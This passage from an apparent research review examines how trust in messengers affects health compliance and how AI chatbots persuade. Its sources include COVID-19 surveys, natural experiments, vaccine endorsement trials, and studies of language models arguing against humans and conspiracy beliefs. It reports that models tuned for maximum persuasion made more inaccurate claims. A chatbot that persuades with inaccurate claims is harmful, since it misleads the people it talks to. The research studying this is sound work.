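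*Trust in Institutions, Not in Political Leaders, Determines Compliance in COVID-19 Prevention* (Badman, Wang and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict this. In late 2020, the researchers asked 3,369 people in 12 countries and territories how often they wore masks and kept their distance in situations where experts would advise it. People who trusted national health institutions or local hospitals and officials complied more, but trust in national political leaders did not predict compliance.

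Part of the disagreement comes from the method. Badman and colleagues analyzed all the kinds of trust together, so their result for leaders describes what trust in leaders adds among people who trust health institutions equally. If a president and a health agency give the same advice, people who already believe the agency may have little left to learn from the president. The two studies agree on the narrower question of trust in particular leaders. Devine and colleagues also separated governments from their leaders, and found no significant correlation between trust in the current leader and any of their main outcomes.

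Devine and colleagues found that Americans who trusted Donald Trump complied less, were less favourable to vaccination and believed more conspiracy theories, while trust in other American institutions generally went with more compliance. Trust seems to strengthen whatever message the trusted person gives. A study that pools leaders who urged caution with leaders who dismissed it could therefore find no overall relationship between trust in leaders and compliance, even if every leader had a large influence on their own supporters.

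Badman and colleagues also asked how openly governments had explained their reasons, invited feedback and admitted uncertainty. Openness was linked to more compliance only when it was also linked to more trust. Otherwise, it was linked to the same or even less compliance. Explaining the reasons for a rule may therefore work partly by making the institution seem credible, much as strong arguments made the speaker seem more expert in Petty and colleagues' experiment. But all the answers came from a single survey, and people who trust an agency may simply remember it as more open.

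### Other reasons to comply

Seyd points out in *Coronavirus restrictions* that most people in Britain kept to the first lockdown even though trust in government was fairly low. This is hard to explain if compliance depends on political trust. People may have complied because they were afraid of the virus.

Seyd and Feifei Bu examined trust and compliance with pandemic rules using seven waves of surveys in Austria, Britain and Germany between April 2020 and February 2021. Trust was strongly associated with compliance only among people who had little fear of COVID-19. Frightened people tended to comply whether or not they trusted the government. The researchers had expected fear to matter most at first and trust to matter more as fear faded, but the surveys did not show this pattern. In Austria, for example, compliance became more strongly associated with both fear and trust in the first months.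 The association with fear then weakened, but the association with trust did not rise again until the end of the period.

Fear and trust partly overlap, because most people learned how dangerous the virus was from someone else. A person who stayed home out of fear may have been trusting a doctor or a news broadcaster. But political trust was almost unrelated to how risky people thought the virus was, so if trust did produce the fear, much of it was probably trust in sources other than politicians.

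The law is another explanation. People whose office and local pub have closed will stay at home whether or not they trust the government, and a fine can deter people who reject the reasons for a rule. *Political trust and health compliance during a health crisis* found that the legal status of a behaviour seemed to affect whether a study linked it to trust. Penalties can hide such a link by making trusting and distrusting people behave alike.

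People also copy their neighbours. If trusting people tend to live among others who wear masks, researchers using survey data may mistake the effect of a local norm for an effect of trust. Self-reporting can also exaggerate the link between trust and compliance. Almost all the data that Devine and colleagues pooled came from people describing their own behaviour, and supporters of a government may be reluctant to admit breaking its rules.

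Finally, compliance might increase trust, since someone who has given up months of social life for a policy has a motive to believe in the people behind it. The outbreak could also have raised both trust and compliance. Several studies recorded a surge of trust in governments at the start of the pandemic, even in Britain. Devine and colleagues think trust more plausibly raised compliance and vaccination than the reverse, but they cannot rule the reverse out. Research on political trust has the same problem well beyond COVID-19. *Does Political Trust Matter?* (Devine, 2024) reviewed 61 studies of what political trust predicts and found that 77% of the data came from designs that measured everything at one point in time.

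Most of these problems would exaggerate the importance of trust, but comparing people who trust an institution with people who don't can also understate the importance of the institution. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of people would stay at home without an official warning. After a health agency issues one, 90% of those who trust the agency stay at home, and so do 85% of those who say they don't. If the two groups are the same size, the correlation between trust and staying at home is only about 0.08, even though the warning changed most people's behaviour. People who tell a survey that they distrust an agency may still believe what it says about a virus. The weak correlations therefore neither support nor refute the credibility position.

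### Two hosts on the same network

Natural experiments come closer to showing cause. In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control changes conditions for some people but not others, for reasons largely unrelated to who they are.

The two most popular programmes on the American cable network Fox News, *Tucker Carlson Tonight* and *Hannity*, aired back to back and had conservative hosts. They covered similar topics in similar ways throughout 2019, but diverged in early 2020 over the coronavirus. By late January, Carlson was warning that it was a serious threat. Sean Hannity barely mentioned it for most of February, then played it down and accused Democrats of exploiting it. By mid-March, he was treating it as seriously as Carlson.

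Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Opinions as Facts*, surveyed 1,045 Republicans aged 55 or older who watched Fox News. Hannity's viewers reported changing their behaviour, for example by washing their hands more or cancelling trips, four to five days later than viewers of other Fox programmes, and Carlson's viewers three to four days earlier. But people who did not want to worry about the virus may have chosen Hannity for that reason.

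To deal with this, the researchers looked for differences in viewing that came from people's schedules. More people end up watching *Hannity*, whatever they think of the host, in places where many televisions are on during its broadcast and Fox News is popular at other times of the evening. The researchers used this combination to predict how far each area's viewing leaned towards *Hannity*, after adjusting for each factor separately. A predicted lean one standard deviation greater was associated with 26% more COVID-19 deaths by 28 March and 38% more by 4 April.

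The evidence is stronger for the direction of this effect than for its size. A simpler comparison, which used actual viewing and adjusted for local differences, gave an estimate of only 4% more deaths by 28 March. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that errors in the viewing data and hidden differences between places made this estimate too low. The timing supports a causal effect. The gap between the two programmes' coverage peaked in mid-February, the gap in behaviour peaked about two weeks later, and gaps in cases and then deaths followed. The estimates assume that scheduling habits affected deaths only through these two programmes, although the researchers also ran analyses allowing for changes in the viewing of other evening Fox programmes.

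This is strong evidence that messages on a trusted channel can change behaviour when the stakes are high. It is much weaker evidence of how much the trust contributed, because the two hosts had similar audiences on the same network and differed in their message. Carlson's viewers heard more about the virus and more reasons to worry, and they heard both from someone they chose to watch every week. The study cannot separate these three influences, and it has no comparison with viewers who heard the same warning from a host they distrusted.

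A separate experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues shows that viewers treated opinion hosts as authorities on facts. The researchers asked roughly 1,000 regular viewers of Fox News and its liberal rival MSNBC to guess a statistic, such as the unemployment rate or the number of COVID-19 cases, with a prize for accuracy. Before guessing, each viewer could choose a clip from a news programme or an opinion programme to help them. About 75% of Fox viewers and 60% of MSNBC viewers chose opinion, although the news programmes were more likely to cover the statistics. Raising the prize from $10 to $100 made no difference. Both networks have argued in court that viewers should not take their opinion hosts literally.

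### The CIA's vaccination campaign

An episode in Pakistan came closer to changing trust itself. In 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad. It recruited a Pakistani doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in the city as cover for collecting DNA from the compound's children. The health workers the doctor hired did not know its real purpose. *The Guardian* exposed the scheme that July, and the Pakistani Taliban used the story to accuse health workers of spying and to claim that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilize Muslims.

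*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) compared children born before and after the exposure, in districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties. The researchers expected parents in strongly Islamist districts to hear more of the Taliban's message and find it more credible. Vaccination rates in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support fell by 23% to 39% relative to districts at the 10th percentile. The researchers found no sign that vaccination rates in these districts had been diverging before the exposure.

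The fall in vaccination seems to have come from parents refusing vaccines rather than from a shortage. Vaccination drives were at least as intense in the Islamist districts, and families there also became less likely to take sick children to formally trained doctors. Because the vaccines had not changed, this is better evidence that institutional trust matters than any of the COVID-19 correlations.

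The effects of the two events are still hard to separate, because the exposure of a real plot and the Taliban's campaign against vaccination came together. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann note that the Taliban had been attacking vaccination since the early 2000s and that the scandal made its case more credible. The scandal therefore took away a reason to trust health workers and also gave parents a true and relevant argument for suspicion. The content of the propaganda mattered too, as vaccination fell more among girls than boys, which fits a rumour that the polio vaccine was meant to sterilize girls. Trust in other sources also mattered, since vaccination fell more where more people supported the Taliban and got their news mainly from religious leaders.

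The study also measures only the difference between districts. If the scandal put off parents everywhere, the total loss was larger than these figures.

### Bolsonaro's speeches

Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, undermined public health advice by publicly dismissing the risks of COVID-19 and advising against isolation. In *More than Words*, Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata (2023) tracked what people did next using location data from about 60 million mobile phones, so they didn't have to rely on self-reports.

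Ajzenman and Cavalcanti explain that the study compared municipalities by their support for Bolsonaro in the 2018 election, after removing fixed differences between places and changes that affected the whole country on a given day. In an earlier version, Ajzenman and colleagues found no significant difference in the trend before the speeches. Afterwards, social distancing weakened in places that supported the president compared with those that did not. In-person card spending also rose immediately. The effects came mainly from places with greater access to the media, more active Twitter accounts and more evangelical Christians, an important group of Bolsonaro's voters.

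The whole country could hear the same speech, so differences in wording cannot explain why places responded differently. This supports the credibility position more directly than the Fox News study does. But a vote for Bolsonaro is only a rough measure of trust in him. His supporters may already have wanted to keep working and taken the speech as permission, or found its reasoning more convincing because it matched what they already believed. Some of the gap could also have come from his opponents distancing more in reaction to him.

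The Brazilian result is compatible with Badman and colleagues' finding that trust in leaders did not predict compliance. Their survey did not include Brazil, and it measured whether people followed health advice, which Bolsonaro's followers were disregarding because of what he said. Researchers need to assign messengers to audiences at random to learn whether the same words would have worked from someone else.

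## Trusted messengers against plain information in health campaigns

During the pandemic, several research teams ran the experiment that was missing in Brazil by randomly assigning the messenger or the facts each person received. The main drawback is that most measured intentions rather than behaviour.

### Endorsements, guidance and facts

The largest project, reported in *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), consisted of 10 experiments with 85,191 American adults between 2020 and 2022. In October 2020, the researchers asked people how likely they would be to get a free COVID-19 vaccine. Some read that a particular person or body had endorsed it, and a control group read no endorsement.

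About two-thirds of the control group said they were likely to get the vaccine. Donald Trump's endorsement lowered that share by 9.2 percentage points, because it put off Democrats more than it encouraged strong Republicans. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, a leading government expert on infectious diseases, raised the share by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. When people read both endorsements, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

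The researchers repeated the test in spring 2021 with people who were still unvaccinated. This time no endorsement raised people's intention to get vaccinated, including those from the basketball player LeBron James and the news anchor Jorge Ramos. Endorsements from Joe Biden and Barack Obama each lowered it by about 10 points, among both Democrats and Republicans. Baxter-King and colleagues suggest that these people may have taken any endorsement as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine.

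Other experiments tested official guidance and facts. The table compares the main results.

| Message | Audience | Change in percentage points | Clear difference by party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's endorsement, October 2020 | All adults | −9.2 | Yes |
| Fauci's endorsement, October 2020 | All adults | +5.5 | No |
| Biden's endorsement, spring 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | −9.7 | No |
| Obama's endorsement, spring 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | −10.9 | No |
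| Official mask guidance, June 2021 | All adults | +6.0 | No |
| Official mask guidance, September 2021 | All adults | +1.5 | No |
| Booster facts, late 2022 | Vaccinated adults without a booster | +8.3 | No |
| Booster facts, late 2022 | Parents of vaccinated children without a booster | +16.2 | No |

Baxter-King and colleagues conclude that guidance and facts, when they work, move people of every party in the same direction, while politicians' endorsements may do more harm than good. About half of their tests of guidance and facts showed no effect. They did not preregister the analyses, because their public health partners needed answers quickly.

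The mask guidance contained no argument, so these results don't show that argument matters more than source credibility. The researchers asked who should wear masks indoors and offered three answers. For some people, they added "Following CDC recommendations" to one answer (the CDC is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency). More people then chose that answer, both in June, when the agency had exempted vaccinated people, and in September, when it recommended masks for everyone. The added words gave the answer a little of the agency's credibility.

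The booster message told people that "doctors and researchers" were warning of a winter surge, and cited the CDC for the claim that vaccines and boosters were the best protection. The control group heard only that a surge was likely. The most effective message in the project therefore combined facts with references to trusted experts, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The endorsement experiments were also a hard test for the credibility position. Everyone, including the control group, had to assume that the vaccine was safe and effective and had only mild side effects. People mainly look to an expert's endorsement to learn whether this is true, but these participants had already read it in the question. This may be why even an endorsement by the person's own physician did not clearly help.

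In a September 2021 experiment, unvaccinated adults imagined a friend, their doctor or the CDC telling them that lots of unvaccinated people were in hospital with COVID-19 and that the virus had become more contagious. Others imagined the same messengers saying more specifically that over 90% of these patients were unvaccinated and that the new Delta variant was as contagious as chickenpox. The extra detail made no difference to these adults, most of whom had turned down the vaccine for months. About 20% said the information would make them more likely to get vaccinated, whichever version they were given. The main analysis pools the three messengers, so it does not show whether people listened more to a doctor than to a friend.

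### Leaders and their audiences

Trump's endorsement may have made some of his own voters more willing to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, studied 387 Trump voters who were not yet fully vaccinated. Some watched a clip of Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News, and others watched Tom Frieden, a former director of the CDC, give five facts about it. In the control group, which saw no video, 35% said they would not get fully vaccinated, compared with 34% of those who saw Frieden and 24% of those who saw Trump.

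A focus group of Republicans had already responded well to Frieden's five facts and said that hearing from Trump would not persuade them. People may be poor judges of what will change their minds. But the experiment was small and not preregistered, and the effect of Trump's clip was barely statistically significant. The clips also differed in content, since Trump called the vaccine safe and about 95% effective, while Frieden spent part of his time on the economy.

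Endorsements from religious, political and medical authorities can also fail. *Authority endorsements backfire and social norms fail to increase vaccination intent* (Karpa, Pisareva and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,420 parents in Kazakhstan in March 2025 about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Some read that the country's Grand Mufti, its president or its Chief Sanitary Doctor had endorsed it. Without an endorsement, 76% of parents said they would vaccinate their children or already had. Each endorsement lowered that share by 6 to 7 percentage points, although the doctor's effect was only marginally significant.

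The researchers attribute the fall to resentment of the authorities after compulsory COVID-19 vaccination, but their data give this explanation mixed support. Parents who trusted the government reacted as badly as those who did not. No endorsement had a significant effect among the 529 parents who still had to decide because their children were not yet vaccinated. The overall fall must have come mainly from parents who had already vaccinated their children, or from chance differences in how many such parents each group contained. The authorities also described the vaccine differently, with the Mufti calling it halal, the president patriotic and the doctor effective.

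Karpa and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment in Kazakhstan, in which an endorsement from religious leaders reduced COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy by 7.4 points. They think authorities had more influence then because people were still forming their opinions. Their explanation fits the laboratory finding that sources matter most when people have no existing view.

A trusted person may also lack authority on the subject. *Despite misinformation, low trust, and conflict in Somalia, high demand for vaccines* (Aarslew, Haas and Khadka, 2023) reports that about 90% of the people surveyed said they trusted clan and religious elders. Yet an endorsement from these elders reduced by about 8 percentage points the share who agreed that everyone should get vaccinated against COVID-19. An endorsement from the Ministry of Health slightly strengthened agreement. The researchers argue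 that people trust elders in general but do not consider them experts on vaccines. The evidence for a backlash is thin, because the elders' effect was not significant on a finer scale of agreement. About 95% already agreed without any endorsement, so agreement had far more room to fall than to rise.

### The same message from different senders

The experiments so far mostly changed the messenger along with something else, or tested endorsements from people with little medical authority. *Messenger effects in COVID-19 communication* (Favero, Jilke and colleagues, 2021) changed only the name on a message. Between late March and early April 2020, 1,545 American adults saw a social media post that reported a 337% rise in cases within five days and asked people to wash their hands, avoid crowds and stay home if ill. The post was attributed to the CDC, the person's state or county health department,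 the county and the CDC together, or no particular source.

People rated the named agencies 17 to 19 points more trustworthy than the unnamed sender on a 100-point scale, but they were not significantly more willing to wash their hands, avoid social contact or share the post. The level of government that sent the post also made no difference. This is one of the clearest results against the credibility position, because the label raised trust in the sender without detectably changing people's intentions.

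This evidence is weaker for advice that people have not heard before, because by then the same instructions were everywhere and many participants gave the highest possible answer regardless of who had sent the post. The estimates are also compatible with a modest effect. The confidence interval for the effect of the CDC's name on hand-washing runs from about −1 to +9 points.

*The doctor knows or the evidence shows* (Kikut, 2023) tested whether trust and evidence reinforce each other. In the experiment, 398 American parents read a quotation from a fictional doctor recommending COVID-19 vaccination. In one version, the doctor built trust by saying they had vaccinated their own children. In another, the doctor cited clinical trials in thousands of children that showed over 91% effectiveness and very few serious side effects. A third version included both, and a control included only the recommendation.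 Parents then rated how persuasive the quotation was and answered questions about whether vaccinating their child was safe and worthwhile.

| Version | Perceived persuasiveness (1 to 6) | Favourable beliefs about the vaccine (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.67 | 4.24 |
| With trust-building | 4.36 | 4.98 |
| With evidence | 4.39 | 4.80 |
| With both | 4.44 | 4.92 |

Trust-building and evidence each helped, but using both was no better than using one. Kikut takes this as support for dual-process theory, because trust-building mattered less once parents had evidence to assess. The pattern was statistically significant for perceived persuasiveness but not for beliefs, which the sample was too small to test well.

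A simpler explanation is that Kikut shortened both parts of the combined version to keep the three longer versions the same length. Parents who read it got less trust-building and less evidence than they would have from the full version of each part, so it might have done better at full length. The trust-building was also partly evidence, because doctors who vaccinate their own children have a personal stake in being right and are less likely to do it if they privately think the vaccine is dangerous.

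### What most doctors think

Campaigns can also tell people how many experts agree. For *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 9,650 doctors in February 2021 with the help of the Czech medical association. Of these doctors, 89% trusted the approved vaccines and 90% had been vaccinated or intended to be. In a representative sample of 2,101 Czech adults, the most common guess for both figures was 50%. Only 24% of the invited doctors replied, which could have biased the survey, but 88% of Czech doctors later got vaccinated.

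The researchers showed half of the adults charts of the doctors' answers and followed everyone for nine months. Two weeks after seeing the charts, this half estimated doctors' support 5 to 6 points higher than the control group did and were about 3 points more likely to intend to get vaccinated. More of them then reported getting a vaccine, and a gap remained at the end of the study. Few messages in this field have had such a lasting effect on reported behaviour.

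The charts worked partly as an authority cue. They gave no reason to think the vaccine was safe, and they could persuade only people who considered doctors competent and honest. But the number of doctors who agree is also evidence, and Bayes' theorem shows how strong it can be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor has a 90% chance of trusting a vaccine if it is safe and a 50% chance if it is not. The approval of one doctor picked at random then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Each doctor who does not trust the vaccine contributes a ratio of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. If nine out of ten random doctors approve, the combined ratio is

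1.8⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 40.

If only five approve, the ratio is 1.8⁵ × 0.2⁵, or about 0.006, which is strong evidence that the vaccine is unsafe. People who wrongly think doctors are evenly divided therefore have a sensible reason to hesitate, and learning the correct figure removes that reason. The calculation overstates the effect, because doctors who have read the same trials and guidelines are not independent sources. Still, a survey of the profession is much stronger evidence than one doctor in an advertisement, because a campaign could find a doctor to praise the vaccine even if most had doubts.

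Before the pandemic, an American experiment, *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, called perceived agreement among experts a "gateway" belief because raising it also made attitudes to vaccines more favourable. The sample was small and unrepresentative. In later research from Poland, *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, Czarnek and Kossowska (2024) found that people who perceived more scientific agreement had much more favourable views of COVID-19 vaccines, with correlations of about 0.7. But in two experiments, telling people about the agreement changed their estimates of it without significantly changing their attitudes or intentions.

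Timing may explain part of the difference. Only 9% of the Czech sample had been vaccinated when the study began, while the Polish experiments took place in December 2021 and June 2022, after most people had decided whether to get vaccinated. The Polish experiments were also smaller, so they could have missed an effect as small as the 3-point rise in intentions that Bartoš and colleagues found.

Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations*, tested the effect of a doctors' recommendation in a California vaccination campaign. They texted patients of UCLA Health, a large healthcare system, about a new COVID-19 booster and used medical records to see who got it. Their analysis covers 314,824 people. Of those who received no text, 12.4% got the booster within four weeks. A text saying that UCLA Health's doctors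 strongly recommended it raised this rate by 1.32 percentage points.

Most of that rise may have come from the reminder. The 14 texts in the trial raised uptake by an average of 1.13 points, and most did not mention doctors. When the researchers added the doctors' recommendation to texts that already told patients to "claim your dose" and gave a booking link, uptake changed by 0.09 points (confidence interval −0.40 to +0.59).

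In an online experiment, text messages raised intentions to get the booster when they explained how it differed from earlier vaccines, who could get it or how severe COVID-19 could be. In the field, these messages had no detectable effect beyond that of a simple reminder. Experiments that measure only intentions may therefore overstate how well a message works.

These results fit the reach position best, because receiving a text mattered more than what it said or whom it cited. The sender may still have mattered. Every text began with the name of the patients' own healthcare provider, and every patient had already accepted the first course of COVID-19 vaccines. The same reminder from an unknown number might have had no effect. The text about doctors also gave no figure for how many agreed, so it did not fully test the Czech method.

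### A chatbot against public health materials

Only one of these trials compared an AI directly with official information. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Their children were old enough for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical and other cancers, but as far as the parents knew, had not had it.

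The researchers assigned the parents to one of four groups. One saw no message. Another spent at least three minutes reading about 600 words from their country's public health authorities. The other two spent at least three minutes talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to encourage vaccination and given each parent's main reason for not having vaccinated. One version of the chatbot answered in its usual style, and the other replied in a conversational tone, in at most three sentences.

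The table shows how much each approach raised parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating their child, compared with no message.

| | Immediately, in standard deviations | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health materials | 0.53 | Still higher | Still higher, by 0.17 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Chatbot, conversational style | 0.33 | Still higher | No significant effect |

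The materials and the usual chatbot were about equally persuasive at first. The materials' advantage after 45 days is less certain, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the difference between the groups isn't significant. Fewer parents than planned took part, and about 30% had stopped responding by day 45. None of the approaches increased the number of children whose parents said they had vaccinated them.

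Uneven dropout may have made the chatbots look slightly more effective than they were. About 19% of parents assigned to them did not answer the main question after the session, compared with 10% to 13% in the other groups, and parents who dropped out were a little more hesitant to begin with. Sehgal and colleagues adjusted for this statistically. On the other hand, the design favoured the materials, because few parents would spend three minutes on a health leaflet without being paid. Parents chose to spend about a minute longer with the usual chatbot than with the materials.

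In the trial, a chatbot with a personalized argument did no better than a page of standard official text. The trial does not show why, because the two differed in both source and content. Parents may have trusted the health authorities more, or the official text may have been clearer and easier to remember. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show parents the same text, attributed either to the chatbot or to the health authorities. The shorter chatbot answers had the smallest immediate effect, which suggests that the amount of information mattered, but those answers also differed in tone.

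Two other trials that Sehgal and colleagues discuss were more favourable to chatbots. In an American trial, a chatbot raised parents' intentions to vaccinate more than a CDC brochure did, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot, and the researchers measured intentions only in the same session. In China, parents who could consult a chatbot whenever they liked for two weeks were much more likely to book or obtain the HPV vaccine for their daughters than parents who were offered nothing. The Chinese trial ran through schools, which may have given the chatbot some of its credibility. It also did not test whether two weeks of access to a nurse or an official website would have worked as well.

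## What makes AI persuasive when the source is held constant

In the HPV trial, the chatbot and the official text differed in both source and content, so their effects could not be separated. Several research teams have avoided this problem by using an AI speaker throughout and changing only how it argues. Their experiments are the strongest evidence for the view that AI influences beliefs through the quality of its arguments.

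### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of these experiments, which tested 19 language models on 707 British political issues and collected 76,977 responses. In each conversation, a model tried to persuade the participant of a given position. The table shows how many attitude points various changes added to the effect.

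| Change | Effect before the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Picking replies by predicted persuasiveness, open Llama models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Picking replies by predicted persuasiveness, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 8.3 | 2.3 |
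| Information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

After a language model has learned from a huge body of text, its developer adjusts how it behaves, a stage called post-training. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be about the same size, so the gain of 3.5 points probably came from post-training. Based on the researchers' trend line, using 100 times as much computing power would add slightly less, 3.2 points. OpenAI does not disclose what it changed, so nobody outside the company can tell which part of the post-training helped.

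The researchers also adapted models specifically to persuade. They trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This made a small, freely available Llama model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so developers without the largest models can also build persuasive AI.

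Giving the models a participant's age, politics and reasons for holding an opinion added less than half a point to their persuasive effect, much less than many people had feared. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear gain from interaction. In the *Science* experiments, by contrast, a conversation beat a 200-word message by about 3 points, though the message alone achieved about two-thirds of the conversation's effect.

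The most successful of eight randomly assigned instructions to the model was to use facts and evidence. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on long, sympathetic conversation, both did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Human campaigners use both techniques, which may still work for humans because people may not feel that a chatbot sympathizes with them.

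To explain the result, Hackenburg and colleagues measured each conversation's information density by counting its checkable claims. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Differences in information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions. But they randomized the instructions, not the number of claims, and a model told to use facts may also write longer or clearer messages.

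More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Across the experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of claims as accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it had to concentrate on facts. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one Llama model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. That was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

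The researchers estimate that an AI with the most effective combination of settings would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

### AI against human experts

If persuasion depends on information, AI should have an advantage over people because it can recall and type facts faster. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in the 2026 study in which 48% of opponents changed sides. They told the AI to use facts and evidence, and compared it with several groups of human persuaders, including debaters. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

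| Human persuaders | Effect in attitude points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but became only about 1 point more persuasive, which could be chance.

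The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed (a difference of 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). Before coaching, the debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds on each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the number of claims the AI made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. People also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it. Those two ratings fell nearly twice as much as ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was or how well the AI had understood them.

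The AI's advantage over experts therefore seems to come from how much information it provides rather than from greater rhetorical skill. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no detectable difference between human and AI persuaders. This is evidence against the stronger versions of superpersuasion, in which an AI finds words that no human could. The result is less reassuring in practice, because an AI can produce 294 relevant words in under a second and no human can.

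It is less clear why quantity helps. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener. People may also take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case, a possibility Petty and colleagues raised about Chaiken's experiment. The slower AI differed in more than its facts, since it also wrote fewer words and its pauses gave people time to think of objections.

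The AI also raised more money than professionals. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and one with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI had instructions to explain what donations achieve, so information may have helped too. But participants also rated it above the canvassers on emotional appeal and every other technique the researchers asked about, so the test does not isolate the effect of information. The canvassers also had to persuade by text, without using their faces or voices.

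Most of these effects faded. Over a period of months, the AI's effect on attitudes shrank to 1.9 points, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Conversations without facts

A more direct way to test whether facts persuade is to remove them, as *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) did in two experiments with 2,193 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, and an AI summarized the belief in a short statement. Participants rated their confidence in the statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which a chatbot argued against the theory.

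In the first experiment, one group had the standard conversation, and seven other groups each had a version with one change.

| Version | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
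| Participant's own evidence left out of the statement | 13.3 |
| Belief rated before participants gave their evidence | 10.3 |
| AI told not to use facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing facts and reasoning made a detectable difference. In that version, the chatbot still said the theory was false and worked just as hard to build rapport. It relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

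The second experiment added a control group that talked to an AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Their belief in the conspiracy theory fell by only 1.4 points. The standard conversation reduced belief by 14.6 points, and a single message about the participant's theory reduced it by 11.8. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on the AI building a relationship with people or wearing them down through dialogue.

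These results are good evidence that facts and reasoning matter, but weaker evidence that nothing else does. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points or so, which is more than half the standard effect. So warning people about the AI's aim could have reduced its persuasive effect by a few points without the researchers noticing.

The short replies also complicate the idea that more facts persuade more. They contained about 18 claims per conversation, compared with 26 in the standard version. The rate in the British political conversations, 0.3 points per claim, would predict an effect about 2.5 points smaller, but the short version did slightly better. The two studies covered different subjects and counted claims differently, so they do not directly contradict each other. Costello and colleagues suggest that having the right counterevidence may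 matter more than having a lot of it.

Removing the facts also removed authority cues. The standard chatbot could support a claim about the Twin Towers' steel by citing the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Without facts, the chatbot almost never cited sources or expert consensus. In an analysis of the chatbot's messages, belief fell by an extra 4.9 points for each standard deviation increase in factual rebuttal, and by an extra 3.2 points for each standard deviation increase in citing sources and experts. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. Some of the apparent effect of facts may therefore come from the credibility of the institutions the chatbot cited.

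Facts also mattered in election campaigns. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a leading candidate in the 2024 US presidential election and in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. According to Nature Asia, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that in the United States, support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points, and roughly a third of that increase remained a month later.

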